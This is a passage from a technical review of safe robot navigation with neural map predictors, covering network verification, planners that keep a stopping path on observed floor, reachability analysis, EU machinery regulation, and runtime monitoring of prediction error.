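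−1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.9 ≤ output ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.3.

Over the allowed inputs, the left side is never below −42 and the right side never above 24.3.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a property, the verifier splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately, a method called branch and bound. For example, the interval bound of 32 cannot prove that the output never exceeds 30. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0 and repeating the interval calculation gives upper bounds of 24 for the negative half and 26 for the positive half, which proves the property. A limit of 20 also holds, but proving it takes more splits. A limit of 18 does not hold, because the inputs 0.5 and 3 give 18.5.

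Verifiers can also branch on neurons. If the sum entering a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the verifier treats the two cases separately, and in each case the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. Three of the four neurons in the example are of this kind, so there are at most 2³ = 8 cases. A hundred such neurons give up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, good bounds let the verifier settle most cases in large groups.

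### Properties of a map predictor

A designer could ask a verifier to prove at least three things about a map predictor:

- The output agrees with the partial map on every observed cell.
- If the network predicts a wall at some unseen cell, it still does so after any five observed cells flip between free and occupied, as they might through sensor noise.
- If the robot has seen a wall from the rooms on both sides, the predicted map has no opening through it.

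Running the network on every altered map is not a practical way to check the second property. In a map of 100 by 100 observed cells, the number of ways to choose five cells is

(10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996) / 120 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁷.

At a million maps per second, this would take about 26,000 years for a single partial map.

A verifier instead covers all these maps with one continuous set. If every cell could take any value from 0 to 1, the set would contain every possible map, and hardly any predicted wall could be proved to hold across it. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets, which allow linear limits on how inputs vary together. If αᵢ is the degree to which cell i has flipped, from 0 to 1, and all the αᵢ must add up to at most 5, the set contains every map with up to five flips. It also contains impossible maps, such as one with ten half-flipped cells. A proof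 for the whole set holds for the real maps, but a counterexample may be one of the impossible ones.

The third property is harder to prove in general because the rest of the map could be anything. A verifier would probably have to check it around particular maps.

The closest published test to missing map cells uses photographs. In *ModelVerification.jl*, Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024) placed a black 6-by-6-pixel block at random on 100 small images and checked whether the classification stayed correct. It stayed correct for 54 images with one network and 72 with a deeper one, and the verifier gave a definite result in every case. The deeper network had 10% more parameters, but verifying it took 1,086 seconds instead of 94.

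### The specification gap

Formal methods are meant to ensure that a system behaves as desired, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that this phrase is ambiguous without a formal specification. For a map predictor, the most important requirement is that any cell predicted free is really free. A formula for this requirement would have to include the cell's true state, which the partial map does not contain. A proof can therefore establish that the predictor is robust or consistent with the measurements, but not that it is correct.

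A predictor can be perfectly robust but useless. For example, one that marks every unknown cell free passes the flipped-cell test because it predicts no walls that a flip could remove. In the route test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, assuming that unknown cells were free produced the most unsafe routes.

Too much robustness would make a predictor worse. With cells 0.1 m wide, a 0.9 m doorway in a thin wall is nine cells wide. Maps of a closed door and of an opening the robot has only just glimpsed may differ in little more than those nine cells. A network whose prediction is proved to stay the same when any ten cells are flipped would have to predict the same space behind both.

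Verification works best when the inputs contain everything the specification needs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so its engineers could write ten properties in terms of them. These properties are among the benchmarks in an annual contest for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).

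Another benchmark in the contest makes up for a missing specification by adding a second network. The first network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from each image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A designer could similarly attach a network trained to recognise plausible floor plans to a map predictor. A proof would show only that this added network classifies every predicted map as plausible. It would probably classify both a corridor and a cupboard behind the same closed door as plausible, so the proof would not show which one is there.

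### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on seven of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
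| Indoor object recognition under tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Generated vehicle images with a judge network | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers chosen to include hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGGNet16 result shows that a large network can sometimes be verified. How far the inputs may vary matters as much as the network's size. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 mm, far less than a robot's position error.

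The YOLO detector is the closest of these to a map predictor, because it outputs 21,125 numbers on a 13 by 13 grid. But its property requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object, whereas the flipped-cell property would have to hold for every predicted wall cell. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a segmentation, inpainting or map-prediction network.

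NNV3 supports segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image and so resemble map predictors. Tumlin and colleagues state that exact verification fails for large segmentation networks, such as those that mark regions in lung X-rays. They instead sample inputs from the set, run the network on each and apply conformal prediction to the outputs. This takes little more computation than running the network, but it gives a probability instead of a proof. The samples are variations on a given input, so the result does not extend to new buildings. They do not list map prediction among the application areas.

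Training can make a network easier to verify, but it often reduces accuracy. One image classifier in the table's hard group, trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255, classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly. The same design trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly. A map predictor trained for provable robustness might also lose accuracy.

A proof also depends on the verifier and on the exact network. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds numbers. Engineers may also compress a network's weights to 8 bits to fit the robot's hardware, which produces a slightly different network. Tumlin and colleagues tested weight errors of that size in one layer of a digit classifier and still proved the answer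 for 69 of 100 images.

Searching for counterexamples takes less computation than proving there are none, and developers could already do it for a map predictor, for example by looking for five cells that, when flipped, remove a predicted wall. But a search that finds nothing proves little. One benchmark contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The simplest entrant, which runs a standard search and then a single round of bounds, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

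### An attempt on a navigation network

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried to verify a network for a small wheeled robot that follows a track of Lego road plates. They trained it on 385 photographs to find the centre of the track in a grey image of 112 by 112 pixels. They kept it to 234,136 parameters to make verification feasible. The property was local robustness:

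for every image x with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖N(x₀) − N(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here x₀ is a photograph from the dataset, N(x) is the predicted point, and ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any pixel or coordinate. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the predicted point should move by no more than δ.

Most of the tools gave no answer. Two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one was inconclusive. The team found α,β-CROWN unsuitable, without modification, for a network that outputs coordinates. That objection is weaker now, because in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 62 problems on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts and so also output numbers instead of classes.

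An earlier version of NNV did return bounds. With a pixel change of 0.001, the horizontal coordinate could lie anywhere from 9 to 107 and the vertical one from 19 to 97. With a change of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input, but loose bounds from the verifier could produce the same result. Adding a training penalty for violating the property made the network satisfy it more often in tests but did not tighten the bounds.

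They also conclude that such proofs usually apply only around images in the available data, so unseen images have no guarantee. This would limit a map predictor even more, because the robot's partial map changes with every scan. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 problem, which is far too long for a robot that must prove a property for every new map while driving.

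### Guarantees by construction

Some properties need no verifier, because the software around the network can enforce them. For observed cells, it discards the network's output and copies the measurement back:

final value of cell j = measured value if the robot has observed j, otherwise the network's prediction.

The first property then holds for every input and every network, even a badly trained one, and verifying it requires checking one line of code. MapEx and the diffusion models described earlier already keep observed cells this way. The property only guarantees that the map agrees with the measurements, so a glass wall that the lidar recorded as free space stays free in the map.

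Copying also mostly ensures the third property. Suppose a wall is three cells thick, and the robot has seen the outer row of cells from each room but not the middle row. The network's prediction for the middle row cannot open the wall, because either outer row alone keeps it closed. An opening can appear only if the lidar missed cells in both outer rows. Even then, a planner that accounts for the robot's width will not route through an opening narrower than the robot.

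Voting can make the predictions robust to flipped cells. The software divides the grid cells into 11 groups by a fixed rule and runs the network 11 times. Each run receives the observed cells of one group, with all other cells marked unknown. The majority decides whether each unseen cell is wall or free. A flipped cell belongs to only one group, so five flips can change at most five votes. If all 11 runs predict a wall, at least six still do after any five flips. The 11 runs therefore cover all 8.3 × 10¹⁷ altered maps. A vote of nine to two would withstand three flips. However, each run receives only about an eleventh of the evidence, which would probably make the predictions worse, and a developer would have to measure by how much.

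Limits on the network's output can restrict the damage from a wrong prediction. If the software caps every predicted probability at 0.98 and the planner gives a cell with probability p of being occupied a traversal weight of 1 + 20p, no predicted cell has a weight above 20.6. A false wall can then cause a detour but cannot remove the only route to a goal. Alternatively, the software can let the network add obstacles to the planner's usual map but never remove any. The prediction then cannot open a route that the planner would otherwise treat as blocked, but the robot loses any benefit from predicted free space.

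The software can also store a second layer that records which cells the robot has measured, and prevent the network from writing to it. With this layer, the planner on Achey and colleagues' walking robot could have distinguished predicted cells from observed ones.

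## Keeping collision safety independent of the prediction

Once the software records which cells the robot has measured, a designer can set a stricter rule that the robot may drive only over floor its sensors have found to be free and must always be able to stop there. The predictor still influences where the robot heads, so a cell wrongly predicted to be free can send it the wrong way, but not into a wall if the map of the observed space is right.

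### Splitting the plan at the frontier

Elhafsi and colleagues built this rule into the planner that uses their neural process. Each plan runs all the way to the goal and has two parts. The known part, σₖ, crosses observed space and ends at a frontier. The unknown part, σᵤ, continues from there through predicted space. The planner looks for the two parts that

minimize c(σₖ, σᵤ) + h(σᵤ, Φ)

under these conditions:

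- σₖ starts at the robot's current state, and σᵤ ends at the goal.
- The two parts meet at the frontier with the same state and the same control input.
- Both parts respect the robot's dynamics and control limits.
- Every state on σₖ is free of collision.
- No state on σₖ is an inevitable collision state.

Here c is the total travel time, Φ is the predicted occupancy and h is a penalty for crossing space that is probably occupied. Φ appears only in the penalty, and the penalty depends only on σᵤ. The last two conditions, which keep the robot from hitting anything, do not involve the predictor, so a bad prediction can only make the planner choose a worse path among the safe ones.

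An inevitable collision state is one from which the robot will hit an obstacle or enter unobserved space whatever it does. A robot can be in such a state without touching anything, for example when driving down a narrow corridor too fast to stop before the end wall. The definition treats unobserved space like an obstacle because it may contain one. The planner that Dixit and colleagues used with their inflated chairs avoids these states too.

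The penalty is

h = α ∫ 1 / (1 − Φ + ε) ds,

where α is 0.25 and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A metre of floor that is certainly free adds 0.25 s to the plan's cost. A metre with a 50% chance of being occupied adds 0.5 s, one with a 90% chance adds 2.5 s and one with a 99% chance adds about 25 s. The planner therefore goes around a probable wall if the detour is short, and otherwise plans through it.

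Solving this problem exactly at every step would take too long, so the software finds a path with a grid search, smooths it, and computes the fastest speed profile along it. It enforces safety by requiring zero speed at the end of σₖ. If any of these steps fails, the robot drives the rest of its previous plan, which ends at a standstill on observed floor. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore always has a way to stop. In open space it rarely has to stop this way, because it replans about twice a second and the frontier has usually moved ahead by the next replan.

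Elhafsi and colleagues trained the predictor on 75 random mazes and simulated a small car in 30 new ones. The car took 7–8% longer than the best possible trajectory, whatever its top speed. A baseline that drives to the frontier nearest the goal fell further behind as the top speed rose. An earlier planner with similar travel times needed about 11 times as much computation per step. Perfect predictions did not make the car faster, so prediction errors were not slowing it down.

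In one maze, the grid search planned a path through space that was probably occupied, although the network had correctly predicted a hallway to the left. The planner corrected the path before the car reached the frontier, so the mistake caused no delay. However, each maze had only one route, and the training and test mazes came from the same generator, so wrong predictions could waste much more time in a real building.

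### The speed limit set by observed space

The rule makes the robot slower. A robot that brakes at a m/s² and has d metres of observed free floor in front of it can stop in time only if its speed is at most

v = √(2ad).

With braking at 2 m/s² and 1.5 m of visible floor, the speed limit is √6, or about 2.4 m/s. Robots also need time to process a scan before they brake. During a delay of t seconds the robot travels vt metres, so the condition becomes vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d, where v is the robot's speed, a is its braking deceleration and d is the length of visible floor.

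| Observed free floor ahead | Top speed, no delay | Top speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 2.4 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.5 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 5 m | 4.5 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 6.3 m/s | 5.4 m/s |

With no reaction delay, a robot must see four times as far ahead to drive twice as fast safely. This matters most at blind corners and in doorways, where the robot may see only a metre or two.

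A prediction cannot raise the speed limit, but it can help the robot lose less time while obeying it. In the mazes, the car swung away from a corner before reaching it, which let it take the turn faster. The car stayed on observed floor as it swung, so it broke no safety rule. When Elhafsi and colleagues shortened the lidar's range to 2.5 m, every method did badly, including the one with perfect predictions, because the car had to slow down before it could reach its top speed.

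### Computing the safe states

A robot may be able to avoid unseen space by turning away instead of braking in a straight line, but a gust or a slippery floor may carry it further than planned. Reachability analysis accounts for both possibilities by determining, for every state, whether the robot has some sequence of controls that keeps it safe under the worst disturbance.

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) applies reachability analysis to a robot that maps as it drives. The software treats everything the sensors have not covered as an obstacle. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the known free space, negative outside it. The value V(x) is the smallest l the robot will reach from x under the best possible steering and the worst possible disturbance. States with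 V above zero are safe. The others form the backward reachable set, from which the robot may end up in unseen space however well it steers.

For a robot moving in a straight line towards the edge of known space, without disturbances, V is d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the edge, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. With 1.5 m of known floor ahead, a speed of 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², V is 0.5 m, the distance left after an emergency stop. At 2.4 m/s, only 0.06 m is left.

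The control rule is short:

control = the planner's command if the state is inside the safe set, otherwise the safest control u*.

The planner can be any program, including a neural network with no guarantees, because the safety controller takes over at the boundary of the safe set. An out-of-date safe set is still valid because the known free space in a static building only grows, so a slow computer makes the robot more cautious without making it less safe.

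Slow computation was the main obstacle to using this method on newly mapped space. In simulations with a simple model of a car, recomputing the safe set from scratch took 21 to 52 s on average. Bajcsy and colleagues reduced this to between 0.6 and 1.2 s by starting from the previous solution and updating it only around newly observed floor. The faster update wrongly excluded at most about 0.5% of the states and never added an unsafe one.

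They then tested the controller with a trained planner that steers by camera images. In a simulated scan of a Stanford building, the robot hit a door when it used the planner alone. With the safety controller, it turned in place to see more of its surroundings, then went through the doorway. A real TurtleBot hit a chair without the controller and avoided it with the controller. Each result is a single demonstration. For the hardware test, the team mapped the room beforehand and revealed only the part in the camera's view, because the live map was slow and inaccurate. The test therefore does not show how well the method works when the map has errors, and the method's proof assumes that the sensors make no errors.

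In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) considers the reachability calculation too slow to repeat for every new local map, so he trains networks on solutions computed in advance. The software calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle directly, and the network supplies only a correction for the robot's dynamics, which can reduce that distance but never increase it. The safe set therefore never includes a recorded obstacle, however wrong the network is. The network can still underestimate the correction. If the true stopping distance is 1 m and the network has learned 0.6 m, the robot brakes 0.4 m too late.

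### Hidden people and vehicles

Both the split plan and the reachability method assume that obstacles stand still. Suppose a person steps out from behind a corner 1.5 m away and walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. To stop before they meet, the robot's speed v must satisfy v²/4 + 1.5v/2 ≤ 1.5, which limits it to about 1.4 m/s instead of 2.4 m/s. Even then, the person may walk into the stationary robot. Roboticists call a robot passively safe if it is always at rest when a collision happens.

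In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) assume there is a hidden vehicle wherever the edge of a car's field of view cuts a lane whose traffic has right of way and could cross the car's path. This vehicle may be anywhere along the edge and have any speed up to 110% of the limit. Their software calculates every place the vehicle could reach in the next 2.25 s. On a road with a limit of 14 m/s, this area extends about 35 m beyond the edge.

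The car may carry out a plan only if both the plan and the braking manoeuvre that follows it stay clear of all those places. If no new plan passes, the car performs the braking manoeuvre from its last approved plan. The induction is the same as in the split plan, since the car always has a verified braking manoeuvre available.

In one simulation, a container hid one arm of a T-junction until the car was about 2 m from the lane it was joining. A planner that ignored hidden traffic approached at 9 m/s and braked too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. With the set-based check, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. If no vehicle had been there, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

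The worst case covers only hidden traffic within the assumed limits, which exclude a driver going at twice the speed limit. The method can also be too cautious. When a passing vehicle hid a lane that the car had just partly observed, the software did not retain that observation and slowed the car more than necessary. Orzechowski and colleagues expect better traffic predictions to make the ride smoother, while the braking manoeuvre still guarantees safety.

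### What a wrong guess costs

When collisions are out of the question, a prediction error costs distance, and a planner can weigh that cost in advance. Learning over Subgoals, a planner that Stein, Bradley and Roy introduced in 2018, does this by estimating three numbers for each frontier. Arnob and Stein (2023), in *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information*, give the expected cost of trying frontier a as

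Q(a) = D + P·S + (1 − P)·[E + min Q(next)].

D is the distance to the frontier through known space, and P is the probability that the goal lies beyond it. S is the expected distance from the frontier to the goal if the goal is there. E is the distance lost exploring a dead end and turning back, and min Q(next) is the expected distance to the goal through the best remaining frontier. A network estimates P, S and E, while D comes from the observed map.

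Suppose frontier A is 5 m away and has a 0.9 chance of success, with 20 m to travel beyond it if it succeeds and 10 m to lose if it fails. Frontier B leads to the goal for certain and costs 35 m, including after a failed attempt at A. Then

Q(A) = 5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 + 35) = 27.5 m,

and the robot chooses A. If A turns out to be a dead end, the trip costs 5 + 10 + 35 = 50 m. The robot has lost 15 m compared with going straight to B, and it has hit nothing.

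The same formula gives the extra distance caused by a badly calibrated predictor. Q(A) is 50 − 25P, so A is better only if P is above 0.6. If the network predicts 0.9 but only 30% of such frontiers lead to the goal, the robot will choose A and travel 42.5 m on average, 7.5 m more than with B.

The robot reaches the goal whenever a route exists, because it removes each failed frontier from its list and a building has a finite number of frontiers. Arnob and Stein tested this in three simulated environments. The average trip lengths below are in grid cells for the first two and in metres for the third.

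| Planner | Fork in a hallway | Parallel hallways | University buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning, unseen space counts as free | 303 | 206 | 45.0 m |
| Learned, uses information near each frontier | 323 | 236 | 47.9 m |
| Learned, uses the whole partial map | 205 | 141 | 40.8 m |
| Complete map known in advance | 205 | 108 | 31.8 m |

The older learned planner, which uses only information near each frontier, did worse than planning without learning in all three. At the fork, the correct hallway had the same colour as the area around the starting point, which the robot could no longer see when it had to choose. The newer planner, which passes information along a graph of the whole partial map, chose correctly every time.

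The university buildings came from real floor plans with added clutter. In them, the older planner's poor guesses made trips 7% longer than the planner without learning did, while the newer planner made them 9% shorter. The test covered 250 trips but only nine held-out plans, so the figures could differ considerably on another campus. Arnob and Stein note that the planner's safety also depends on a correct map. Since a bad guess only makes the trip longer, a robot can work out afterwards how far it would have travelled with another planner on the same trip, a technique called policy replay.

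### Systems that drive faster on predicted floor

Other designers let the planner use predicted cells in its collision check. The robot can then drive faster than it could using only the floor it sees, but it can crash if a cell is wrongly predicted to be free.

In *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps*, Katyal, Polevoy and colleagues (2020) tested a one-tenth-scale racing car in corridors, using a U-Net to fill in the unknown cells of its planning map. The car's depth camera had a range of 3 m. Without predictions, the car reached its goal in all five runs at 3 m/s but in only one of five at 4 m/s. With predictions, it succeeded in three of five runs at 4 m/s, and in four of five after further training in the test corridors.

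The car's braking distance explains the pattern. Its controller limited acceleration and braking to 2.5 m/s², so it needed 1.8 m to stop from 3 m/s and 3.2 m from 4 m/s. At 4 m/s it could not stop within the 3 m it could see, so the outcome of every run depended on what lay beyond. There were also few runs, and even if predictions made no difference, a gap as large as the one between one success and four would occur about one time in five.

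Wang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based 3D Occupancy Prediction for Autonomous Navigation in Occluded Environments*, trained a network called OPNet to predict occupancy in the space hidden behind objects. Their software stores the measured and predicted maps as separate layers and combines them when it checks for collisions. If both layers have a value for a cell, it takes a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the measurement when the robot has an accurate lidar. A cell that neither layer covers counts as free. With a threshold of 0.5, a cell measured as 60% likely to be occupied and predicted as certainly free would get 0.48 and count as free. The prediction can thus change the result when the measurement is weak. Copying measured cells into the combined map unchanged would prevent this.

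OPNet missed about one in five of the hidden occupied cells in its validation scenes (81.6% recall). In simulation, a drone flew 100 times through cluttered rooms and 100 times through corridors. Planning with OPNet's predictions led to fewer emergency stops than treating unknown space as free. The average per flight fell from 1.5 to 0.26 in the rooms and from 0.21 to 0.06 in the corridors, with similar flight times. The success rate rose from 86% to 92% in the rooms and fell from 93% to 90% in the corridors, but both changes could be due to chance.

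A third planner treated all unknown space as occupied. It succeeded in only 70% of the room flights and 63% of the corridor flights, and it took 72% longer in the rooms. These results are limited evidence against relying on observed space alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of known space to plan in, and they do not report collisions separately, so some of the drones may have got stuck without hitting anything. The split plan also partly avoids the shortage of known space, because it plans through unknown space to the goal and only requires the robot to be able to stop before entering unknown space.

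Mahesh, Poyrazoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction*, supplement a partial map with instructions about the next turn, like those a co-driver gives a rally driver. Their system, PaceForecaster, takes a coded instruction such as "sharp right turn" and predicts both the space around the corner and a point to aim for. They tested it in simulated polygon-shaped environments with increasingly winding routes, at top speeds of 2 and 3 m/s.

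| System and setting | Reached the goal without prediction | Reached the goal with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 4 m/s | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 (4 of 5 after further training) |
| OPNet, rooms | 86% | 92% |
| OPNet, corridors | 93% | 90% |
| PaceForecaster, 2 m/s | 88% | 89% |
| PaceForecaster, 3 m/s | 66% | 90% |

The PaceForecaster figures are averages over four levels of difficulty. Predictions made almost no difference at 2 m/s. At 3 m/s they restored the success rate to about its 2 m/s level, so the robot could travel 1 m/s faster and still fail in roughly one run in ten. In a more realistic simulated maze, the robot reached its goals in 8 of 20 runs with predictions and 4 of 20 without. The instructions came from a program that knew the whole environment. A human co-driver would sometimes give wrong instructions, and Mahesh and colleagues did not test the effect of such errors.

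All three systems improved on planners that already took risks with unseen space or drove too fast for what they could see. None was tested against a planner that keeps a verified way to stop on observed floor and uses the same predictions to choose its route. Tordesillas, Lopez and How designed a similar planner, which computes a fast trajectory into unknown space together with a safe one in known space. Wang and colleagues object that such a planner uses computation on backup trajectories that the robot rarely follows, but the extra computation seems worthwhile for a robot that works around people.

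### When the predictor becomes part of the safety system

In the split plan, an engineer can replace or remove the predictor without redoing the safety argument. Once predicted cells enter the collision check, the engineer can no longer do so, and this difference has legal consequences in the European Union.

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most robots sold for work but exempts machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Under this definition, a predictor that decides whether a robot may drive at 4 m/s towards a blind corner probably has a safety function, while one that only ranks frontiers probably does not. This is an interpretation, since the regulation does not mention map predictors.

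The regulation defines a safety component as a part or piece of software that fulfils a safety function and is sold separately. A predictor sold as an add-on for collision avoidance could meet this definition, but one that the manufacturer builds into its own robot would not. Either could still need assessment by an outside body before sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that require this assessment. One consists of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another, according to the copy of the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, is machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that ensure safety functions.

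It is unclear whether a map predictor is "self-evolving" if its weights no longer change after training, and the regulation's list of definitions does not include the term. Cristal Standards (2025), a company blog, argues that such systems evolved during training, so most machine-learning components would fall under the stricter rules, but this interpretation is not binding. A predictor that continues to train in each new building, as the racing car's did, would be harder to exclude from the category.

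The duties themselves are specific. In the version of 29 May 2026, the European Union's regulation requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a dangerous way, including while the machine is learning. The machine must keep a log of the safety software versions installed after sale for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour have three further duties:

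- They must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- They must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software and keep it for a year.
- It must be possible to correct them at any time in order to keep them safe.

The requirement about errors is the hardest for a map predictor to meet. No predictor can avoid every false free error, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement only by keeping such errors from becoming hazards, for example by limiting the robot's speed so that it can stop within the space it can see.

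These rules, which replace the Machinery Directive of 2006, apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a bulletin from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of duties for high-risk AI in machines. Under an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, only the Machinery Regulation will contain these requirements, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the regulation.

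A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for a particular law, can presume that its product complies with that law. EUROGIP reports that no such standard for AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation, though manufacturers may use those adopted under the AI Act in the meantime. A company whose robot relies on predictions of unobserved floor would therefore have to persuade an assessor with its own evidence, and showing a very low failure rate would take tests in thousands of buildings. If the robot always stops within observed space, the company could base most of its case on braking distances and sensor tests.

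## Detecting unfamiliar environments while the robot operates

A robot that always stops within observed space can use a bad predictor for weeks without hitting anything. It only drives farther than it needs to, which nobody may notice. The software has to detect when the predictor does not suit the building, both to limit this waste and to protect robots that drive faster by relying on predicted floor.

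Detecting unfamiliar environments is easier in map prediction than in many other uses of machine learning, because the robot can usually check a prediction within minutes. If the predictor places a room behind a door, the robot can drive to the door and measure what is there with its lidar. The robot can therefore measure the predictor's accuracy during the run, without a floor plan.

### Scoring a prediction when the robot sees the cell

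The procedure has three steps.

1. When the planner uses a prediction to make a decision, the software saves the predicted probability of every unknown cell, along with the cell's distance from observed space.
2. When the lidar first measures one of those cells, the software compares the saved probability with the measurement and computes a loss, such as the squared error behind the Brier score.
3. The software averages the losses and compares the average with a baseline from held-out buildings.

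The saved prediction must be the one that influenced the robot's decision. MapEx reruns its predictor as the robot drives, so the last prediction for a cell often comes just before the robot sees it, when the cell's contents are nearly obvious.

Even when the right prediction is saved, the running score is biased, because the cells the robot observes first are mostly close to it and easier to predict. Suppose the Brier score in held-out buildings is 0.04 for cells near observed space and 0.10 for distant ones, which gives a baseline of 0.07 with equal numbers of both. In a new building, both scores are 50% worse, at 0.06 and 0.15. If 90% of the cells scored so far are near ones, the running score is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.069. This is slightly better than the baseline, so the software doesn't detect the problem. Comparing near cells only with near cells (0.06 against 0.04) reveals it.

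The score also depends on the stage of the run. *Estimating Map Completeness in Robot Exploration* (2024) tested a method that estimates how much of a building the robot has covered. The method's error was higher at the start and settled below 10% once the robot had explored half of the building. A fair baseline therefore comes from running the same robot and planner in held-out buildings and recording the score at each stage.

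A second bias is harder to remove because the predictions influence where the robot looks. A wrongly predicted wall can keep the robot away from the place where it would detect the error. The running score therefore misses some false-occupied errors, especially when the robot drives to a goal instead of exploring the whole building. Occasionally sending the robot to an unpromising frontier would help check for these errors but add travel.

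### Checking continually without false alarms

Prediction losses vary from room to room, so a few bad predictions are weak evidence that the environment is unfamiliar. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate accounts for this variation, but the rate holds only if the software runs the test once. If the robot tested 20 separate batches of predictions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

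In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used random data whose average never changed to demonstrate the problem with repeated checks. They computed the usual lower confidence bound, with a 10% error rate, at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. The bound stayed within its error rate at any single size, but the chance that it had failed at least once quickly passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test slow to notice real changes.

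Their own test raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε_tol.

The software raises an alarm when L_t > U₀ + ε_tol, where U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the model's average loss on held-out data, L_t is a lower confidence bound on its average loss since deployment, and ε_tol is the increase the operator will accept. L_t holds at all times simultaneously, so the software can check after every observation. If the true average loss never exceeds the baseline by more than ε_tol, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. The loss must have an upper limit, so the Brier score works but the log-likelihood does not.

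The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a classifier's error rose by more than 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits consistently raised the error that much, although to a person this looks like the mildest alteration. A monitor that measures errors can avoid raising an alarm in a building that looks strange but is easy to predict.

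Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a similar test as a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets repeatedly that the next prediction will be bad. After t predictions the wealth is

M_t = [1 + λ(z₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ(z₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λ(z_t − ε)],

where z is the loss, ε is the tolerated average loss and λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier results. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

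For example, let z be 1 for a wrongly predicted room and 0 for a correct one, with ε = 0.1, λ = 2 and δ = 0.05. An error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a success multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, which takes three errors in a row, or six errors among 20 rooms. An alarm typically takes about 20 rooms if the error rate rises to 30%, and about 110 if it rises only to 20%.

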